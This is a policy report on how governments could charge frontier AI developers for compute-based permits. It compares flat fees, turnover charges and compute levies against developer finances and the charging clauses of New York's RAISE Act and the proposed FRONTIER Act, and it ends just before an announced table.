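# How to charge for permits to train frontier AI models: flat fees, turnover charges and compute levies

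## What is a compute-based permit, and why would a government charge for one?

A compute-based permit is an authorisation or paid registration that a developer must hold before training or operating an AI model whose training uses more than a set amount of computing. The European Union and California already single out the largest models by the computing used to train them, and members of the US Congress have proposed requiring some developers to get government approval. The price of a permit is much less settled. A government could charge every developer the same fee, a share of its revenue, or an amount based on the computing it uses, and these methods can produce very different bills for the same company.

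### Training compute and the thresholds

To train a model, a developer runs data through it many times and adjusts the numbers inside it. The usual unit for counting this arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. The EU's AI Act, as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes it, defines this as any "mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which is the format computers normally use for numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations, while a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares this difference to the one between the distance a car has covered and its speed.

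Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate how much compute one data-centre chip, Nvidia's A100, can provide. It can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten thousand A100s running at full speed would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26.

Legislators have written those two figures into law. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can amend the figure as technology changes, according to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California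 SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and counts any later fine-tuning. A federal reporting rule also used 10^26 until President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Regulators worry about what a model can do. They count operations mostly because they have to decide which models to examine before anyone knows those capabilities. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and the errors a model makes, and fewer errors tend to mean more capability. Heim and Koessler add practical reasons. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and calculate it easily afterwards, and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold spares universities and small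 firms. California's legislators had similar criteria in mind when they required the state's Department of Technology to consider each year whether the law's definitions allow early, simple and externally verifiable decisions about who is covered.

Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, and the number of operations doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. For such reasons, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended using compute thresholds, if at all, as a first filter that leads to closer scrutiny, and Heim and Koessler largely agree. The case for these thresholds has since weakened because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, compute spent running a finished model now does more to improve its answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared EU, US and UK regimes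 and found that none attaches any obligation to that compute.

A compute levy needs a more accurate count of training compute than a threshold does. Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method is not critical for a threshold, because the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year and a small error rarely changes which side of the line a model falls on. But if a developer pays by the FLOP, a count that is 20% too low makes the bill 20% too low, however far the model is above the threshold.

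### Licences, registrations and tradable permits

The word "permit" covers arrangements that give a government quite different powers. A licence is a permission the regulator can refuse. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill that has not become law, would require one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The developer would not need that approval to start training.

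With a registration, the developer files the required information, pays, and goes ahead. The regulator learns who is training what but has no general power to stop them. A law can use both registrations and permits. The proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have required developers of lower-compute models to register in advance, and developers of higher-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or deployment.

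A tradable permit is a right to use a fixed amount of compute for training, say 10^26 FLOP. The government caps the total and lets holders trade permits, so trading sets the price and no official has to.

A cost-based price would depend on which of these forms the permit takes. Recording a registration takes about the same clerical effort whoever files it, but reviewing a licence application can take specialists weeks or months, and some models will need far more of their time than others.

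### Three formulas

For a permit that is not tradable, the three basic charges are simple to write down.

A flat fee is an amount F per permit, so a developer holding n permits pays n × F. A turnover charge is a percentage t of the developer's revenue R, so the developer pays t × R. A compute levy is an amount r per unit of training compute, so a developer that uses C units pays r × C. The quantity each charge is based on (permits, revenue or compute) is its charge base.

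Tax scholars would call the turnover charge *ad valorem*, because it is based on a money value, and the compute levy a per-unit charge, because it is based on a physical quantity. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes by two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, discusses this distinction. A turnover charge therefore rises automatically when a developer raises its prices. A compute levy does not, but it rises when the developer trains a bigger model, even if that model earns nothing extra.

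The formulas leave F, t and r blank. How a government fills them in depends on why it is charging.

### What the money is for

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to redistribute its gains and costs, and to pay for oversight. For pricing a permit, redistribution is much like any other use of public revenue, so the relevant purposes here are recovering oversight costs, discouraging harmful activity and raising general revenue.

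Under cost recovery, the government divides the regulator's budget, B, among the developers it oversees. With N permits, the flat fee F is B/N. The turnover rate t is B divided by the developers' total revenue, and the compute rate r is B divided by their total compute. All three are pro rata assessments and differ only in the measure used to divide the budget. If every developer's training compute quadrupled and the budget stayed the same, r would fall by three quarters and each developer would pay the same amount as before.

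Suppose the budget is $100 million and ten developers hold one permit each. Together they have $200 billion of revenue and 10^28 FLOP of training compute. One of them used 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train a very large model but has only $2 billion of revenue. These are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic.

| Charge | Rate that raises $100 million | Bill for this developer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $10 million per permit | $10 million |
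| Turnover charge | 0.05% of revenue | $1 million |
| Compute levy | $1 million per 10^26 FLOP | $20 million |

The regulator collects the same $100 million each time. This developer's share of it varies twentyfold.

A corrective charge sets the rate first, and the total raised is whatever that rate brings in. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that when an activity harms people who have no say in it, a tax can make whoever carries it out take that harm into account. The rate should equal the extra harm done by one more unit of the activity. For a compute levy, r would be the expected harm to others from one more FLOP of training.

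Nobody can say what that figure is. Faivre and Cen class the size and probability of catastrophic AI harms as inherently speculative. The harm per FLOP also probably varies between models. Adding 10^24 FLOP to an ordinary model probably does not carry the same risk as adding it to the most capable model in the world, yet a levy at a single rate would charge the same for both.

The purpose also narrows the choice of base. Neither a flat fee nor a turnover charge makes the next FLOP more expensive. A flat fee can influence whether a developer crosses the threshold, but not how far past it the developer goes. A laboratory that trained an enormous model and never sold access to it would owe nothing under a turnover charge. Faivre and Cen argue that the corrective case for a base is stronger the closer it is to the harmful activity, while bases close to profit or revenue are better suited to redistribution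 and funding oversight. They do not recommend one instrument over the rest. They also note an old objection to corrective charges, that firms may come to see the payment as the price of carrying on, which is a serious problem if the harm is irreversible.

The goal of raising general revenue determines neither the total to collect nor the rate to charge. Legislators choose a rate based on what they want to spend and what they think the industry can bear, and no budget or estimate of harm limits that rate.

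### How large the sums are

The illustrative $100 million is close to what lawmakers have discussed. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An authorisation allows Congress to provide money later but does not itself provide it. Faivre and Cen report that the centre got up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026.

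By comparison, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes a fifth technology company and gives a total of as much as $828 billion. At the four-company rate, the companies would spend $100 million in a little over an hour. The comparison is loose, because much of that money pays for data centres that serve customers instead of training models, and because the total leaves out developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic that rent much of their computing.

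Even so, it suggests that a charge that only covers the regulator's costs would hardly affect how much the largest companies train. It could still hurt a small company. The $20 million levy in the table is 1% of the small developer's revenue, and it might be due in a year when the developer makes a loss. A charge meant to reduce training at the largest companies would have to be many times larger, and would raise far more than a regulator of the present size could use.

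### Fee or tax

Whether a charge is a fee or a tax affects who may impose it. Faivre and Cen cite the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which defines taxes as "compulsory, unrequited payments" to government. "Unrequited" means that the payer gets nothing specific in return. A fee buys something specific, such as the processing of an application or the right to do what others may not.

In the United States the power to tax belongs to Congress, and the courts have been wary of agencies that seem to exercise it. *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974) concerned a yearly fee of 30 cents per subscriber that the Federal Communications Commission charged cable companies to recover its costs. The Supreme Court read the general statute on agency fees narrowly, as allowing an agency to charge a company for the value of the service it received but not for benefits that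 went to the public. An AI regulator relying on that statute could face the same limit, because much of its work would benefit the public.

Congress can grant a wider power to charge if it does so clearly. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the Court upheld charges that paid for federal pipeline safety programmes, under a statute that told the Transportation Department to base them on measures such as volume, mileage or revenue. An agency acting on its own authority is therefore safest charging a modest flat fee tied to the cost of handling a permit. A turnover charge or compute levy would need explicit words in a statute, because it grows with the size of the payer rather than with the service provided. New York's RAISE Act, a frontier-AI law that takes effect in January 2027, has a charging clause, as do some federal bills.

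Calling the charge a tax could make it easier to pass. As Faivre and Cen point out, Congress can pass tax measures through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas opponents can block most other bills unless 60 senators vote to proceed.

### Fairness, accuracy and avoidance

A government can judge any of these charges by whether it is fair, whether officials can assess it accurately, and how easily a developer can escape it.

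Fairness has at least three meanings here, and each favours a different charge. If it means equal treatment, everyone who needs the same permit should pay the same, which favours a flat fee. If it means ability to pay, companies that earn more should contribute more, which favours a turnover charge, although a fast-growing developer can have high revenue and no profit. If it means that each developer should pay for the cost or risk it causes, it favours a compute levy to the extent that compute tracks either of them. Compute may track risk better than cost, since a regulator probably does not need twice the staff to examine a model that took twice the compute.

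Accuracy depends on whether the regulator can establish the charge base correctly, at reasonable expense, and without relying on the payer's word. Permits are easy to count. Companies already report revenue to auditors and tax authorities, but usually without separating out the part that comes from frontier models. Compute can be counted in principle, but the existing thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, and no government has set up an independent technical means of checking them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

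Resistance to avoidance is the hardest of the three to define. A developer might relabel its products, split itself into several companies, move training abroad or stop just short of the threshold. Faivre and Cen expect almost any definition of AI activity to lead to some of this. But what counts as avoidance depends on the purpose of the charge. A corrective levy has worked if it leads a developer to train a smaller model. If a developer did the same under cost recovery, other developers would have to make up the lost revenue, because the regulator's budget would stay the same.

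## How far apart can a developer's revenue and its compute be?

A turnover charge and a compute levy can give the same developer quite different bills, because the companies that earn the most often don't do the most training. OpenAI earns less than Anthropic but probably uses more compute. Google's parent company gets most of its revenue from advertising, and a few well-funded laboratories train models without selling anything.

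Revenue has become easier to find because some developers have sold shares to the public and had to publish their accounts. Compute is harder to find because developers seldom disclose how many operations they have used, so outsiders estimate it from what a developer pays for it or from the chips it uses. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips that would have the same combined speed. Both kinds of estimate include experiments and inference (running a finished model for its users) as well as training.

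### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $20.9 billion, according to the technology site TechSpot. Both have kept growing. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. In September OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue (the current pace scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Its yearly revenue is therefore $13 billion based on the last full year, or about $50 billion based on the current pace.

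OpenAI's compute bill has grown about as fast as its revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the company's cloud computing costs as $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it had $33.2 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It also reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, but about $94 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. The charge arose because investors held notes that could turn into shares, and the notes rose in value with the company. The operating result is a better guide to its finances. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan,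 2026) reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion.

Anthropic therefore had about 70% more revenue than OpenAI that quarter. Part of the gap comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. By Epoch AI's median estimates, however, OpenAI was using more compute at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100-equivalents to Anthropic's 1.19 million. OpenAI's plans for 2026 suggest that it is still ahead.

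The two measures of compute don't match well either, so a dollar of compute spending clearly doesn't buy a fixed number of FLOP. Anthropic's 2025 compute bill was about 42% of OpenAI's, yet it ended the year with more than two-thirds as many H100-equivalents. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, that it may pay less because it relies heavily on chips designed by Amazon and Google, or that the two bills may include different things.

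### Google and Meta

When a developer is part of a conglomerate, both its revenue and its compute are uncertain. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents computing to other companies and runs Gemini models for business customers. Google splits the rest between Google DeepMind, its frontier lab, and uses such as recommending videos. Epoch AI's best guess for DeepMind is 1.58 million H100-equivalents, but the figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

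Meta's frontier laboratory had about 1 million (range 0.6 to 1.6 million). Outside analysts thought that in mid-2025 Meta was splitting its chips about equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. The two uses are hard to separate because the recommendation systems are now also large models built on similar designs.

Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025, about thirty times OpenAI's, but Google DeepMind's compute was probably a little smaller than OpenAI's. Alphabet doesn't publish what its frontier models earn, and much of their value comes through products that Google would sell anyway, such as search advertising.

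A developer can run the largest known training run without having the most chips. xAI, the fifth large American developer and now part of SpaceX, had about 0.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the fewest of the five. Yet its Grok 4 had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Other developers may have trained larger models without disclosing the compute. SpaceX has since rented one of its data centres to Anthropic, so the company that owns the chips isn't always the one training on them.

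### Developers with little or no revenue

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of a developer with compute but no revenue. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024. It has raised more than $3 billion, and in mid-2026 it still had nothing on sale. The company hasn't said how much compute it has used, but we can work out how much it could afford.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula for the cost of a training run:

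cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

This estimate uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, the figure for an Nvidia H800. At 25% utilisation, meaning the chip achieves a quarter of its peak speed, it performs about 9 × 10^17 FLOP an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 110 million chip-hours, which cost about $225 million at $2 an hour. Varying utilisation from 15% to 35% and the hourly price from $1.50 to $3.00 puts the cost between about $120 million and $560 million. A laboratory with $3 billion could therefore pay for a run above California's threshold without ever having any revenue from customers.

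Some Chinese developers have little revenue but spend heavily on compute. MiniMax and Z.ai publish many of their models' weights, the numbers fixed during training, so anyone can download and run the models. Both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI compiled the accounts they had to disclose. The table compares their figures with those of the two American companies. The compute bill includes research, training and inference, and the last column divides revenue by that bill.

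| Developer and period | Revenue | Compute bill | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.95 billion | $1.82 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | $16.3 billion | $0.80 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.66 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $180 million | $0.29 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $192 million | $0.14 |

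The highest ratio between revenue and compute is thirteen times the lowest. Anthropic's ratio nearly tripled between 2025 and the first half of 2026. The figures cover different periods and some come from journalists (Anthropic's for 2025 are from reports of its internal projections), so the exact ratios matter less than the spread.

### Final runs, experiments and serving users

A compute levy would normally cover only part of a developer's compute bill. Rules such as California's count the operations that went into a particular model, and a developer uses most of its compute for other things.

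OpenAI's 2024 compute spending is the best-documented example. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts the cost of inference at $1.8 billion. Denain and Wu put research and development compute at about $5 billion, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The final runs were thus about 10% of research and development compute spending and about 7% of the total of about $6.8 billion.

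Denain and Wu then checked whether OpenAI was unusual. They took the research and development compute spending that MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed, estimated the FLOP behind each company's published models and converted them into dollars with the formula above. Final runs came to 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost they could only estimate at $5 million to $51 million. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12%. They also note that final runs probably make up a larger share of the actual FLOP than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

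At OpenAI's ratio of experiments to training, a laboratory that spent $225 million on a final run would spend about another $2 billion on the research around it. A company with Safe Superintelligence's funding could probably afford one such run at that ratio, and several if it experimented less.

A developer's final training run can shrink while its total compute spending grows. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Over the same period, the company's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion a year. A levy on final runs would have fallen from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, while a levy on all research compute would have nearly doubled.

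Developers also divide their compute differently between research and serving users. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool and doesn't publish a finer breakdown or explain how it divides the pool between uses.

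These shares affect forecasts of how many models a regulator would oversee. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) predicts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. It assumes that 40% of all AI compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. OpenAI's 7% covers one company in one year, while these figures cover the whole industry, so they needn't match. But if the industry's share is closer to OpenAI's, the paper's method would produce fewer models above 10^26 FLOP, or smaller ones.

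### Why revenue and compute diverge

Much of the gap arises because a developer pays for training before the model exists and earns money from it afterwards. Anthropic's compute spending fell from 251% of its sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Anthropic attributes part of the fall to having bought the capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which kept its bill steady while demand surged. The ratio can also rise again. In the third quarter of 2026 the company had to buy extra compute at short notice, which Nolan reports cost much more than compute under its long contracts.

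Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and much of the rest spread over the years to 2045. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70%, by value, of an earlier list of seven contracts. If sales disappointed, Anthropic would still receive the compute, and its revenue would fall further behind.

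Developers can also pay for compute with money that doesn't come from their models. Google and Meta can use advertising profits, and OpenAI relies on investors. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI lost $9.3 billion on its operations with $5.7 billion of revenue, but it held more than $73 billion in cash and securities, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. A company in that position doesn't need revenue to train a larger model next year, as long as its investors expect revenue later.

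Developers that publish their models' weights give up some of the revenue those models could earn. Once the weights are public, a cloud company can run the model and charge its own customers, often without paying the developer. The developer may still gain users, reputation or a share of some other market, but little of that appears as revenue.

A model may also be useful inside the company that made it. Anthropic's staff use Claude for their work, and the cost of running it for them is included in the same accounting line as training. Kumar and Manning list automated research and the monitoring of other models among the internal uses of AI. A developer that kept its best model private and used it only to build the next one would have no sales from it, even if it were the most capable model in the world.

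Finally, developers need different amounts of compute to reach a similar result. Denain and Wu expect companies behind the frontier to spend less on experiments, because they can learn what works from published papers, rumours and the leaders' models, including by training on those models' outputs (distillation). MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs fits this idea and Z.ai's low share doesn't, but Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle it. Even if the idea is right, revenue remains uncertain. A follower that trains with less compute could earn more per FLOP than a leader or, like MiniMax in 2025, much less per dollar spent.

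### Four invented developers

Charges are easier to compare using invented figures, because real ones change every quarter and omit much of what a regulator would need. The four developers below are fictional, though each resembles one of the cases above. Compute here means the total training compute, in one year, of the models that need a permit.

| Developer (invented) | Description | Revenue in the year | Training compute in the year |
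|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sells access to its models | $50 billion | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| B | Conglomerate with a frontier laboratory | $400 billion for the group, of which $10 billion from AI | 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| C | Well-funded laboratory with no product | None | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| D | Small developer that publishes its weights | $0.6 billion | 0.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

The regulator must recover $100 million a year from these four developers alone. Their compute totals 10^28 FLOP.

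The compute figures are large by 2025 standards. A's is ten times that of the Grok 4 training run, although A would probably spread it over several models. At 25% utilisation, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, and A's training would take more than a third of that. This is too much for final runs alone if OpenAI still divides its compute as it did in 2024. But OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, and another year of growth at that rate would reduce A's share to about a tenth.

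At $225 million per 10^26 FLOP, C's training would cost about $2.7 billion excluding experiments, close to the total Safe Superintelligence is known to have raised. D's training would cost about $675 million, slightly more than its revenue for the year, and D is much bigger than MiniMax or Z.ai was in 2025.

Developer B's position depends most on the measure used. Its group revenue is eight times A's, but its AI revenue is a fifth of A's and its compute is 70% of A's.

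## What do current laws and bills charge frontier developers?

New York has passed a law that makes the largest frontier developers pay their regulator's costs, and a bill in Congress would add a federal registration fee. Neither sets an amount or a formula, but both specify which developers pay, which costs the money covers and what happens if a developer doesn't pay. Both would exempt a laboratory like the hypothetical Developer C, which trains very large models and sells nothing.

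### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 and signed amendments rewriting it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state agency that supervises banks, insurers and cryptocurrency firms.

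The charge is in section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A "large frontier developer" may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, until it has filed a disclosure statement with the new office and paid its share of the costs. A developer is "large" if it meets two conditions:

- It has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
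- Together with its affiliates, it had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

The short disclosure statement lists the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The developer renews it every two years or whenever the information changes. The office has no stated grounds for refusing a complete statement, so the requirement is a registration rather than a licence.

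The charge covers much more than the cost of filing these statements. Large developers pay "pro rata shares" of "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the whole article of law. That includes reviewing incident reports, receiving quarterly summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and producing an annual report from 2028. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but pay nothing towards the office, so the large developers pay for its work on the smaller ones too. The article sets no cap on the total.

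### Pro rata to what?

Section 1428 doesn't specify the measure used to set the shares. It could be revenue, training compute, the number of models or something else.

The method of splitting costs can greatly change a developer's share. If the invented Developers A, B and D were the only payers, Developer B, the conglomerate, would pay a third of the costs under an equal split, 40% under a split by training compute, 89% by group revenue and 17% by AI revenue.

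The office can write rules to implement the law, but until it adopts a formula, no developer can work out its share from the statute. Disclosure statements don't have to include revenue or compute, but the office may require further information, so it can collect the figures it would need.

The department's existing practice gives some idea of what it might do. Under New York's Financial Services Law, insurers share the cost of insurance regulation in proportion to the premiums they write in the state. For banks, the same law lets the department's superintendent decide what proportions are just and reasonable. The department has used two-part assessments for banks and, since 2023, for licensed cryptocurrency firms. One part reflects the time examiners spend on firms of a similar size and type, and the other reflects how much business the firm does.

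If the office copied the insurance method, it would probably charge developers by their revenue from New York customers. Developers would then have to separate their sales by state, which is harder for a model sold through cloud partners than for an insurance policy. The banking method seems to fit better, because the legislature has again left the proportions open. But the office will have no record of supervisory hours when it opens, so it would have to estimate them for the first year or two.

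### The FRONTIER Act's fee

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925 and shows that it went to two House committees. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system the bill proposes.

Section 4(k) closely resembles New York's section 1428. A large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. It would have to renew the statement every year. The compute threshold is again 10^26 operations, but the financial conditions differ. Over the preceding 36 months, the developer and its affiliates must have had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" tier requires more than $5 billion of revenue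 and at least $10 billion of development spending.

The bill directs the Under Secretary to charge fees "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection". The subsection covers only the register, so the fees would pay for receiving and checking statements and publishing a list of the developers that have filed. They would not cover writing safety rules, reviewing incident reports or licensing private assessors. New York's equivalent clause refers to the whole "article", which makes its charge far larger.

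Some invented staffing and cost figures illustrate the difference. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as companies that an earlier federal draft would have covered. If those five paid equal shares and each official cost $250,000 a year including overheads, a federal register with two officials would cost $500,000 a year, or $100,000 per developer. A New York office with twenty would cost $5 million a year, or $1 million per developer.

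The federal fee would still be a small part of what the bill costs developers. Each large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year. Each very large one would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safety practices continuously and report at least every six months. Developers would pay the auditors and assessors directly rather than through the government, and the cost would depend on how much work they did.

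A flat fee would be the obvious choice, since the register's costs hardly depend on who is registering. But the charging clause doesn't require one, and the Under Secretary could divide the costs differently.

### Will the federal fee survive?

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version of the bill and promised that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the text was still not out, so it is uncertain whether the updated bill keeps the fee.

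The July bill included a fee. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill mentions the duty to register and the public list of developers but not the fee.

The updated version changes how federal and state charges would interact. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and New York's RAISE Act was among its targets, according to the sponsors' summary. If that clause had displaced most of the act's duties, New York's assessment would have had little left to fund. Broadband Breakfast reports that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive under the updated version. A large developer could then owe both a federal fee and a share of New York's costs.

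H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so a federal fee would need a new bill. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte, who led the original version with Trahan, is still in talks with her but has not formally joined the updated one.

### What happens if a developer doesn't pay

In New York, a developer that fails to file its statement, or fails to correct false information in it, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year) after notice and a hearing. The office can also recover an amount equal to the unpaid assessments. If a developer's share of the costs were $1 million, it would owe about $1.37 million after ignoring the law for a year, whereas the penalty alone would be cheaper than complying. The daily penalty doesn't apply to late payment by itself, which leads only to recovery of the debt.

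If a large developer fails to transmit a document the law requires, the state's attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A disclosure statement might well count as such a document.

The FRONTIER Act would charge developers a larger daily penalty, $10,000, for operating without a current statement, giving false information in one or paying the fee late. Over a year that is $3.65 million, more than thirty times the $100,000 fee in the example above. The Act is weaker on collecting the fee, though, because Section 4 has no clause for recovering unpaid fees.

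That gap probably matters little, because a developer that hasn't paid cannot legally operate its frontier models, and the US Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction to enforce the section. The section also has a general penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, but it is unclear whether a court would apply it to a late fee, since the bill sets a specific penalty for that.

Even the federal daily penalty is trivial for the biggest developers. Developer A, with $50 billion of annual revenue, takes in $3.65 million in about 40 minutes. The risk of a court order to stop operating would be a much stronger reason to pay.

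### Other laws and bills

California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same two conditions as New York's law. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it has no register or charge, so the state pays for oversight out of its general budget.

Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. Developers will presumably pay the auditors, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. Tam's overview doesn't mention a government fee in Illinois, but it also omits New York's assessment, so this is only weak evidence that Illinois charges no fee.

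The EU's AI Act doesn't charge developers of general-purpose models for supervision, and notifying the European Commission of a model above the threshold is free. The Act uses revenue only to cap fines, at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Two stronger proposals appeared in Congress shortly after the FRONTIER Act was updated. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would license model releases, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues compare the two proposals' powers but not their funding. Both would need far more staff than a register does, so a fee clause copied from the FRONTIER Act would cover very little of the cost.

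The SAFE AI Act could also limit compute without charging for it. Hashim and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input to limit.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a published framework that is not yet a bill, would raise much more from developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that every AI company would need a public charter and would have to seek approval again every ten years. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve the rest. Charter fees would fund the authority, which would also manage federal testing of AI systems. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's fee, these fees would have to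 cover the whole cost of supervision. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so nobody can yet say how many companies would share that cost.

### "And" tests and "or" tests

Under both the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, a developer that misses even one of the conditions for being charged pays nothing, however far it exceeds the others.

In July 2025 Anthropic proposed transparency rules for the largest developers of frontier models. As examples of possible thresholds, it gave annual revenue of about $100 million or spending of about $1 billion a year on research and development or on capital. The proposal covered disclosure, not fees, but a government could use the same kind of test to decide who pays a charge.

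The table shows the results of all three tests for the invented developers, assuming that they operate in New York and that each one's revenue is similar from year to year. The training costs are based on the earlier estimate of about $225 million for 10^26 FLOP.

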